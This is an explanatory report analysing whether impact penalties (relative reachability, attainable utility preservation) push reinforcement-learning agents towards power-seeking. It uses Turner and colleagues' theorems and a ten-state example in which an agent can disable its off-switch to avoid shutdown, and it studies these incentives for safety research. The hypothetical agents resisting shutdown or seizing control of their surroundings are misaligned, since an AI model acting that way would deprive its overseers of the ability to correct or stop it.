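# Do Relative Reachability and Attainable Utility Preservation Encourage Power-Seeking?

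## The question and the ideas it needs

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two methods for discouraging an artificial agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Both are impact penalties (also called impact measures or impact regularisers), which a designer subtracts from the agent's task reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its situation. Researchers developed them for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

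Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both address side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an agent rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the agent will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but electrical sockets and walls would then need penalties too, and nobody can list everything in a room that a machine might damage. An impact penalty is meant to cover all of these cases without a list.

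*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes relative reachability, which penalises the agent for making situations harder to reach. If the agent breaks the vase, it is penalised because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of goals other than its task. Both penalties protect options, and they protect the vase because many of those options require it to be intact.

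Keeping options open can also be a form of power-seeking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which an agent can be shut down, the best policy for most reward functions seeks power by holding many options open. The paper counts avoiding shutdown as power-seeking because survival leaves an agent more options. It adds that optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, since that would reduce their options. The same mathematics therefore covers both avoiding damage and avoiding shutdown, and a penalty that protects options seems to push an agent towards both.

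*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, gives the opposite reading, that an agent maintaining the attainability of many goals has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself. Which reading is correct depends on the details of the penalty.

### Agents, rewards and values

The penalties and the theorems use the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. At every time step, the agent observes the state, acts and receives its reward.

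A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. To do this, we multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total, and rewards of 1 at every step forever, starting now, add up to 10. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is far-sighted.

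The optimal value of a state, $V^*_R(s)$, is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. A reward function represents a goal, so the optimal value measures the agent's ability to achieve that goal from $s$. It can be computed even for goals the agent will never pursue, and both penalties depend on this. Attainable utility is another name for optimal value, and reachability is the special case in which the goal is to arrive at one particular state. The Q-value, $Q_R(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for $R$.

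The model also needs a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. A no-op is easy to supply in a small simulated world but much harder to supply outside one. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, acknowledged this difficulty in an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, and called it one of the obstacles to using such penalties in realistic settings.

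### Task reward minus a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the general form of an impact penalty like this. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has reached, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state with which the penalty compares it. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight given to that number. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats baseline, deviation and scale as three separate design problems. This is sensible because a designer can change any one of them without changing the others.

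Two examples in Krakovna and colleagues' paper show why the formula weights a penalty with a coefficient instead of prohibiting irreversible actions. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Both agents would by default break something irreversibly, but only the second has to do so to complete its task. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it.

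A penalty can distinguish the two cases by how much task reward the agent would lose by avoiding the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking round the vase loses 0.05 of task reward, that the omelette earns 1, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs adds 0.2 to the total deviation. Then any $\beta$ between 0.25 and 5 gives the right behaviour in both cases. Below 0.25 the agent breaks the vase, and above 5 it doesn't make the omelette. To find a workable value, Krakovna suggests on AXRP starting with a coefficient so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. This relies on the good range being wide enough that one doesn't step over it, which Krakovna grants may not be the case in complex environments.

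A large enough task reward will likewise outweigh a finite penalty on seeking power.

### From penalising influence to protecting options

The idea of penalising an agent's power is older than both methods. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested several approaches to side effects. One was to "penalize influence" by discouraging the agent from getting into positions where it could easily do harm. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, we would prefer that it leave the bucket outside.

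Amodei and colleagues considered empowerment, an information-theoretic measure defined as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's future actions and its future state. Roughly, it measures how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose between. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would gain some if it had the key. Researchers usually have agents maximise empowerment. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising it instead, then explained why that would not quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. If somebody writes down the agent's every action, empowerment reaches its maximum, though the impact may be slight. And an agent penalised for empowerment might smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

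That last objection is that an agent penalized for having options may destroy things. This report is about the reverse problem, in which an agent penalized for losing options may refuse to give them up.

The two later methods chose to protect options, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the fullest reason why. They assume that designers will often get the reward function wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. The agent must therefore still be able to do the right thing after the correction. A factory robot that went to the wrong place can go to the right one tomorrow, but if it has wrecked expensive equipment, a better reward function won't help. Nobody knows in advance what the correct goal is, so the penalty preserves the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. In their small simulated worlds, randomly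 generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

Even Turner, who invented the penalty, was unsure why this should work. In another interview on AXRP, Turner recalls having no formal account of why the ability to pursue random goals should have anything to do with the side effects that people care about. The theorems on power came from Turner's attempt to find one. Turner's later thesis presents attainable utility preservation under the title *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), so the suspicion that the method encourages power-seeking directly conflicts with the aim stated in the title.

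### An example with ten states

A very small world is enough to test that suspicion. It has a start state, an "off" state and eight rooms. The agent makes its only irreversible choice at the start, and after that it is either shut down or free to move.

| Where the agent is | What it does | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Off, for good |
| Start | Disables the off-switch | One of the rooms, with no way back to the start or to "off" |
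| Any room | Stays or moves | The same room, or any of the other seven in one step |
| Off | Anything | Off |

The ten-state example is based on a case in *Conservative Agency* where an agent enters a shutdown state unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. The example shortens this to one step. Its eight rooms stand for whatever a running agent could go on to do. It includes no people, and whoever decided to turn the agent off is represented only by the arrow from the start to "off". It also has no vase, so the only options at stake are those that come from staying switched on.

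The task can be any that requires the agent to be running, such as one that rewards it for each step it spends in a particular room. Without a penalty, the agent disables the switch, because it gets no reward while it is switched off. An impact penalty might weaken this incentive, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it.

### Three things "encourages" can mean

Someone who claims that a penalty encourages power-seeking might mean that it *rewards gains*. The agent's score would then rise because it had acquired abilities beyond those it had in the baseline, whether or not they helped with the task. For example, Amodei and colleagues note that agents built to maximise empowerment avoid walls and pick up keys, even with no other reward.

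A weaker criticism is that the penalty *permits gains* which the task reward favours. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing, so it hides in the factory. It can now do more than a deactivated agent could. If the penalty counts only losses, it does not penalize this gain, and the task reward gives the agent a reason to pursue it. The distinction may not reassure a designer who installed the penalty as a safeguard, but it matters for the remedy because the penalty fails to discourage the gain without creating the incentive for it.

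The remaining possibility is that the penalty rewards the agent for preventing losses that would happen by default. Krakovna's example on the AXRP podcast is a person about to eat a sandwich. Eating it removes every option that involved the sandwich, so an agent whose reward depends on how many states it can reach has a reason to take it away. This is called interference, which means acting to stop changes the agent did not cause, for a reason other than its task. In the same episode, Krakovna raises a more serious worry, that such an agent might have a reason to take control of its surroundings, so that little changes and people can't remove any options. The same incentive could apply to shutdown, which eliminates nearly all of the agent's options.

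Krakovna's proposed test for interference helps to sort these cases. If the task reward is removed, doing nothing should be the best the agent can do. In the ten-state world, a penalty fails this test if it rewards either the gain from staying on or the prevention of shutdown, because the agent would disable the switch even with no task to perform. A penalty that merely permits gains passes, because the agent has no reason to disable the switch until someone gives it a task.

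Whether disabling the switch counts as making a gain or preventing a loss depends on the baseline, even though the agent takes the same actions and ends up in the same room either way. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent would have been off, so staying on is a gain. If it uses the starting state, when the agent was on and could reach every room, shutdown is a loss and disabling the switch prevents it.

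## What the power-seeking theorems define and prove

Turner and colleagues presented *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* at NeurIPS 2021. Earlier drafts assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 version drops that assumption. The argument depends on Propositions 6.6 to 6.12, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 of that version.

Proving the claim in the title "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" requires exact definitions of "power" and "tend". Both definitions depend on a way of counting an agent's options.

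### Options as ways of spending time

Turner and colleagues use a count that depends on how many states the agent can reach, how soon it can get to them, and whether it can stay there. This is finer than the simplest count, which would be the number of reachable states.

Take an agent that follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and add up its visits to each state, counting a visit $t$ steps from now as $\gamma^t$. The result is a list of numbers with one entry per state, called the visit distribution:

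$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ has a 1 in the entry for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and 0 everywhere else. The entries of a visit distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each policy gives one visit distribution, and the set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ of all these distributions represents the agent's options at $s$.

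With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in the "off" state of the ten-state world has a single visit distribution, with 10 at "off" and 0 everywhere else. An agent in room 1 has many, because it can stay (10 at room 1), move to room 2 and stay there (1 at room 1, 9 at room 2), alternate between the two (about 5.3 and 4.7), or go to any of the other six rooms.

A policy's return under a reward function is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by that state's reward. The goal affects only the rewards in this sum. Because the visit distributions depend only on how the world works, researchers can study optimal behaviour before anyone has chosen a goal.

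Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function makes it uniquely best. Many distributions are dominated, and they can often be left out of the theorems. For example, alternating between rooms 1 and 2 is dominated. If one room gives more reward, the agent should stay there, and if both give the same, it gains nothing by moving. Starting from room 1, there are eight non-dominated distributions, one for each room, in which the agent goes straight to that room and stays.

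### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many goals, an idea they take from philosophy. A natural first way to measure this ability is to average the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions.

That average has two faults. It includes $R(s)$, the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent receives whatever it does next. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent is then adding up more and more future rewards at nearly full weight. The formal measure, which the paper writes in capitals, corrects both:

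$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only the rewards from the next step onwards, over which the agent may have some control. Those rewards have the weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is the same as dividing by 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$, therefore turns the weighted sum into a weighted average. POWER is then the best average reward per time step that the agent can expect for a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, on the same scale as the rewards.

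Turner and colleagues don't analyse the ten-state world, but their formula can be applied to it if each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects $R(\text{off})$ at every step, which is worth $10R(\text{off})$ in total when $\gamma = 0.9$. Subtracting the present reward and dividing by 9 leaves $R(\text{off})$, so the POWER of the off state is the average of $R(\text{off})$, which is 1/2. An agent in a room can be in the best of the eight rooms by the next step and stay there, so the same calculation leaves the highest of eight random rewards. The expected maximum of $n$ uniform draws is $n/(n+1)$, so the POWER of every room is 8/9. Neither POWER value depends on $\gamma$.

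Two cases from the paper show why counting reachable states is not enough to measure power. In the first, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. Its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. In the second, the neighbouring state sends the agent straight back. The agent can still reach two states, but if the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. Its POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more far-sighted ($\gamma \to 1$).

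Proposition 5.5 shows that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. This bound is close to zero for a far-sighted agent, so walking from room to room barely changes its POWER. A large drop in a single step must come from a step the agent can't simply reverse, such as being shut down.

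### An action seeks power only compared with another action

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. At a given state, one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. The definition sets no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking on its own.

In the ten-state world, whether disabling the switch gains or loses POWER depends on the comparison. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the start state's POWER approaches 9/10, because the agent can still choose among nine places to spend the rest of time, including "off". The agent's POWER approaches 8/9 if it disables the switch, which removes "off", and 1/2 if it does nothing. So a sufficiently far-sighted agent that disables the switch has slightly less POWER than it had at the start, but about 7/18 more than if it had done nothing. Under the paper's definition,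 this second difference makes disabling the switch the power-seeking action.

These figures depend on the uniform rewards. Suppose instead that $\mathcal{D}$ assigns probability 1 to a single reward function, which pays 1 at "off" and 0 everywhere else. POWER is then 1 at "off" and 0 in every room, and shutdown becomes the power-seeking choice. To argue that rooms give an agent more power than shutdown, one must therefore either justify excluding this distribution or, as Turner and colleagues do, find a sense in which the conclusion holds despite it.

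### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them requires a rule for counting them. For their rule, Turner and colleagues start with any one reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, keeping the list of rewards the same. All the reward functions that this shuffling can produce make up the orbit of the original.

"Most reward functions favour $a$ over $a'$" means that in every orbit, at least as many versions of the reward function strictly favour $a$ as strictly favour $a'$. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, and the same count applies to them, using POWER or the probability that an action is optimal under each distribution as the basis for comparison.

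The reward function that assigns 1 to "off" and 0 to every other state has an orbit of ten reward functions, since the single 1 can go to any of the ten states. In eight of them, the 1 goes to a room, and the agent does best to disable the switch. In one, it goes to "off", and the agent does best to do nothing. In the last, it goes to the start state, and the choice makes no difference because the agent leaves that state at once and never returns.

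This claim is stronger than one about goals drawn at random. It rules out any family of reward functions, closed under shuffling, in which most members favor having less power. It also applies when the agent's reward function is known, because a single reward function has an orbit, as a distribution does.

"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, though, because it includes an exact tie. It also applies only to pairs of states. If most distributions give one state more POWER than a second, and most give the second more than a third, the two majorities may consist of different distributions, so the full ranking may not hold for most distributions.

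### Why the larger set of options never loses the vote

Assume that disabling the switch always puts the agent in room 1. The smaller set of options at the start contains only doing nothing and then remaining off. The larger set includes disabling the switch and then remaining in room 1. Both futures spend one step at the start and then stay in one state forever, so exchanging the names of "off" and room 1 turns the first into the second. Turner and colleagues say in such a case that the larger set contains a *copy* of the smaller one. In general, the exchange may swap any number of pairs of states, and it must turn every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

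Under any reward function that makes doing nothing strictly better, "off" yields more reward than anything the agent could get by disabling the switch, including what it would get by remaining in room 1. Swapping the rewards of "off" and room 1 therefore makes disabling the switch strictly better. An agent that disables the switch and remains in room 1 now gets the reward that "off" used to yield, while an agent that does nothing gets the smaller reward that remaining in room 1 used to yield.

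So exchanging the two rewards turns every version that favours shutdown into one in the same orbit that favours disabling the switch. Because the exchange never turns two different versions into the same one, at least as many versions in the orbit favour disabling the switch as favour shutdown.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A reward function that gives reward only in room 5 favours disabling the switch, and the exchange leaves it unchanged. Reward functions like this have no counterpart that favours not disabling the switch, so they turn a possible tie into a majority for disabling it.

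Proposition 6.6 applies the argument to states. If the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount rate $\gamma$. If the first state also has non-dominated options outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Both conditions hold when the first state is a room and the second is "off".

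Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions and has two conclusions. Both require the options that follow action $a$ to contain a copy of those that follow $a'$, and each also has its own condition.

- Action $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to its present state after taking $a'$.
- Action $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$ for most distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, now. A third route to the same states could upset the exchange.

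The ten-state world satisfies these conditions, so the proposition applies to disabling the switch at every discount rate, but the size of the majority depends on the rate. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state, so it compares room 1 with "off", and equally many reward functions favor each. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that disabling the switch is optimal is $1/2 + 7\gamma/18$, which is 69% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 85% at $\gamma = 0.9$, and approaches 8/9 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

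### Average reward and the avoidance of shutdown

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet the conditions of Propositions 6.6 and 6.9. The exchange has to match whole futures step by step, so one extra corridor on the way to a room can break the match. Their remaining results avoid this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on the rewards it receives along the way.

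The options are then simpler. The results replace visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that wanders through six rooms and settles in the seventh has the same recurrent state distribution as one that goes directly to the seventh and stays there.

Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of 6.6 for these long-run options. If the recurrent state distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER at $\gamma = 1$ for most distributions of bounded rewards. If some of the first state's non-dominated recurrent state distributions fall outside the copy, it has strictly more options and the reverse statement fails. How long the agent takes to reach any state makes no difference.

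Theorem 6.13, which the paper presents as its main result, describes where optimal agents end up. It compares two sets of recurrent state distributions that are available from the same state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to include an optimal distribution. The theorem requires that no state appearing in the two sets also appears in a non-dominated recurrent state distribution outside them. Otherwise, swapping rewards between states to favor the larger set might also change the value of a distribution outside both sets.

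Corollary 6.14 has much weaker conditions. A 1-cycle is a state the agent can stay in indefinitely. If an agent can reach a given 1-cycle and at least one other, then average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the given one. If it can also reach a third, the reverse statement, that these policies tend to end up in the given one, is false. Almost any environment with several reachable 1-cycles meets these conditions.

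Turner and colleagues caution that the corollary applies only to where an agent ends up. It implies that most goals are not best served by a robot standing idle forever in the centre of a room, but it leaves open whether the robot should pass through the centre on its way somewhere else. With shutdown, however, an agent that enters cannot leave, because a terminal state is a 1-cycle with no exit. If most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, they therefore also make it optimal never to enter. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, where "game over" is the terminal state. For most reward functions, the great majority of which have nothing to do with the game's usual score, a player who maximises average reward should avoid an immediate death, because thousands of other outcomes depend on staying alive.

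In the ten-state world, we can count the majority exactly. If a reward function gives each of the ten states a different value, those values can be shuffled among the states in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways. The reward at the start has no effect on the long-run average, so the agent should do nothing only if "off" has the highest reward of the other nine states. That happens in 1/9 of the cases, or 403,200. In the other 3,225,600, or 8/9, the agent should disable the switch. These fractions are the same for any ten different values.

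### How large the majority gets

The 2021 theorems don't guarantee a majority as large as 8/9, because they rely on a single exchange, which can only show that the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as the smaller one. A later blog post by Turner, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, explains how to get a stronger bound by using several exchanges at once. If the larger set contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller one, then for every reward function at least $n/(n+1)$ of the shuffled versions make the larger set optimal.

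"Off" can be swapped with any of the eight rooms, so each version that favours shutdown has eight counterparts that favour disabling the switch. This gives the 8/9 again. The general formula gives a slightly weaker bound when the numbers don't divide evenly. If dying leaves 2 final outcomes and survival leaves 51, the survival outcomes contain 25 separate copies of the death outcomes, so the guaranteed share favouring survival is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the true bound was slightly higher, at 51/53.

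*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, includes formal lower bounds of this kind and an extension to agents that do not choose optimally. In practice, this means the majority grows with the number of things a running agent can do. With a thousand rooms instead of eight, 1,000 of every 1,001 versions would favour disabling the switch.

However, the count depends on how the model divides the world into states. Shutdown loses by so much because the model has one "off" state and many rooms. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that if a large network of harmless states replaced the "off" state, the same theorem would favour entering that network. If "off" were eight interconnected states, the count in the ten-state example would be tied.

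### When seeking power is a detour

Although POWER is average optimal value and optimal agents go where the value is, it does not follow by definition that they tend to seek POWER. The paper's appendix has a counterexample, which Turner had earlier presented as a story in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, under the pseudonym TurnTrout (2019). In the story, a school leaver can go to college, which leads to one of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can also go on to college.

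Trade school gives the school leaver more power, since all three careers remain possible. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal with probability 2/3, because trade school only delays someone who wants a college career. In an example of this pattern in the appendix, with uniform rewards and $\gamma = 1$, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

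The two measures can disagree because they summarise goals differently. POWER is a mean over goals, so a large benefit for a minority of goals can raise it. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals it is optimal for, not on how much better it is than the alternatives.

Turner wrote the 2019 post as a correction after Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the paper, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that an earlier theorem didn't support Turner's interpretation of it. After the college example, Turner gave up hope of proving that agents always seek the most powerful states in their future, because some of those states are too far out of the way.

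Turner and colleagues therefore restrict their clearest claim to what they call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be both POWER-seeking and average-optimal. The ten-state agent is at a fork because it can't move between "off" and the rooms, but the school leaver isn't, because both paths include college.

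### The authors' limits on their results

The theorems apply to finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Random events can also break the symmetries. If two rooms are alike except that one has an unreliable door, swapping them may no longer be an exact symmetry. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but state that they have not proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

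The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which leads to some odd results. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so anyone near a lottery shop formally has the power to win. An appendix proposes a version that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. Under that version, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its surroundings.

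The paper offers less on power over others, which is what worries people most. It conjectures, as an extrapolation, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. It also acknowledges that it is not yet formally understood when seeking POWER disempowers others.

The theorems count all the shuffled versions of a reward function in an orbit equally, but designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that some members of an orbit are more likely than others to come up in practice. They respond that reward functions without bad power-seeking incentives may still be hard to specify. This is plausible, but no theorem in the paper proves it.

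Turner has since become more critical of the work. In a note added in 2023, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* describes itself as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", on the grounds that real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. This is a serious objection to using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. It matters less when comparing the theorems with the two impact penalties, because relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are also defined in terms of optimal policies and reward functions.

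### The vase

Turner and colleagues also use Proposition 6.9 to argue that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately. Any future in which the robot breaks the vase immediately has a counterpart in which the vase stays whole, and a robot that hasn't broken the vase can usually still break it later.

The idea that optimal agents already preserve reachability comes from this remark. On that view, relative reachability would only reinforce the ordinary pursuit of power.

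The word "immediately" matters here. Suppose the robot's room has six positions and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes twelve states. The robot can move or stay put freely and break the vase whenever it wants, but it can't mend it. If a reward function gives each state a different value and the robot maximises average reward, the best state has a broken vase in exactly half of the shuffled versions of that function, so in those versions the robot will eventually break the vase. The remark therefore describes a tendency to keep the option until there is a reason to give it up, which is a much weaker tendency than one to keep the vase intact.

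The result is also consistent with the example in which a robot knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. That reward function is special because it gives the same reward for each position of the box whether the vase is whole or broken. If the vase is on the shortest path and later rewards are discounted, the robot does best to go through it. If the rewards were shuffled among all the states, most of the resulting reward functions would normally depend on whether the vase is broken. Most of them can therefore favour leaving the vase alone at first, even though the reward function the designer wrote favours breaking it.

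## Whether the theorems apply to an agent with an impact penalty

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are suspected of encouraging power-seeking because both penalties favour keeping options open. Most reward functions also favour keeping options open, which is how optimal agents seek power. By this reasoning, adding either penalty to an agent's reward should make the agent seek more power.

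The theorems don't show that an agent with an impact penalty will tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that power-seeking is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to shuffle a list of rewards among the states. A designer doesn't shuffle rewards to choose an impact penalty, but computes it from which states lead to which and which state serves as the baseline. The resulting function may belong to the minority for which power-seeking isn't optimal.

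The ten-state world shows how small that minority can be. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends in a different state from the one it would be in if it had done nothing. Doing nothing leads to "off", so the agent receives no penalty there and a penalty of 1 per step in any room. As a reward function, this penalty is 0 at the start and at "off", and −1 in the other eight states. There are 45 ways to place the two zeros. If the agent maximises its average reward, disabling the switch is strictly better in 36 of them, and the two choices tie in 8. Shutdown is strictly better only under the penalty itself, which is the only one of the 45 functions a designer would use, so the theorem is misleading about this case even though it is true of the 45 as a group.

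Other penalties favour the same choice as most of their shuffled versions. Suppose the penalty at each step is the number of states the agent could reach at the start but can't reach now. It is 9 when the agent is off, since the start and the eight rooms are out of reach, and 2 when the agent is in a room, since only the start and "off" are. Of this penalty's 90 shuffled versions, 73 favour disabling the switch. The penalty itself also favours disabling it, but we know that from comparing 9 with 2, and the other 89 versions are irrelevant to that comparison.

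The inference also uses "favour" in two senses. For most reward functions, options are useful as a means to something else, whereas an impact penalty scores the options themselves, always by comparison with a baseline. Whether the penalty favours power therefore depends on that comparison.

### Which penalties are rewards on states

The 2021 theorems cover reward functions that depend only on the state. A penalty with a starting-state baseline has this form because the baseline never changes, which gives each state one fixed penalty. The usual formula applies the penalty one step early, but this only rescales it.

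An inaction baseline changes over time, so the penalty for the same state may differ between step 3 and step 300. To turn this penalty into a reward on states, we have to add a clock to the state. If the clock runs forever, there are infinitely many states, but the theorems require a finite number. The agent also can't stay in any state, since the clock keeps changing, so the corollary about states in which an agent can remain doesn't apply. We can avoid both problems by stopping the clock once the baseline stops changing. This happens after one step in the ten-state world, but may never happen in a world that keeps changing. If the world is also random, a clock isn't enough, and the state has to include the baseline state too.

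A stepwise inaction baseline depends on the agent's previous state and its last action. Treating each state-action pair as a state accommodates this dependence but changes the counts. A running agent in the ten-state world has eight actions, since it can stay in its room or move to one of seven others. Suppose the model also gives a switched-off agent eight actions, none of which does anything. "Off" then becomes eight pairs, any of which the agent can repeat forever. These match the eight ways of staying in a room, so the exchange argument works only once, and the guaranteed share of shuffled versions for which disabling the switch is optimal falls from 8/9 to 1/2. If the model gives the switched-off agent a single action, the share returns to 8/9. Both models describe the same machine, but the one with more actions also counts reward functions that reward a switched-off agent for choosing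 particular actions that do nothing.

### What the penalty has to outweigh

The theorems are more useful if we hold the penalty fixed and shuffle only the task reward. They then describe the incentive that the penalty has to overcome. As before, let the task reward of each state be an independent random number between 0 and 1, and let the agent be very far-sighted. If it pays $c$ more per step in a room than at "off", with $c$ between 0 and 1, the probability that disabling the switch is optimal is

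$$\frac{8}{9} - c + \frac{c^9}{9}$$

| Extra penalty per step in a room | Share of tasks that favour disabling the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.39 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 0% |

Most tasks therefore still favour staying switched on when there is a weak penalty for doing so. If the extra 0.2 applied at "off" instead, the share of tasks favouring staying on would rise from 89% to 98.5%. The placement of the penalty determines whether it weakens or strengthens the existing incentive to stay on.

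The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the room it reaches after disabling the switch. When it chooses whether to disable the switch, those future rewards are worth 9 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 if $\gamma = 0.99$. If the penalty applies at every step, 1 per step is enough to offset the rewards in both cases. If it applies only once, when the agent disables the switch, it must exceed 9 or 99 respectively, so a coefficient that deters an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ may be far too small for one with $\gamma = 0.99$.

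### Agents that do not choose optimally

All of this assumes an optimal agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces choices. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

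In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If he would choose death, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes him survive. The argument requires only this switch in behaviour, so it also applies to a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. If $n$ such rearrangements of the parameters never produce the same result, the parameters favouring the larger set of outcomes outnumber those favouring the smaller by at least $n$ to 1, as they do for optimal agents.

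Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. Suppose a planner chooses its actions to reach the screen its reward function ranks highest at step 1,000. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, so for most reward functions the planner leaves.

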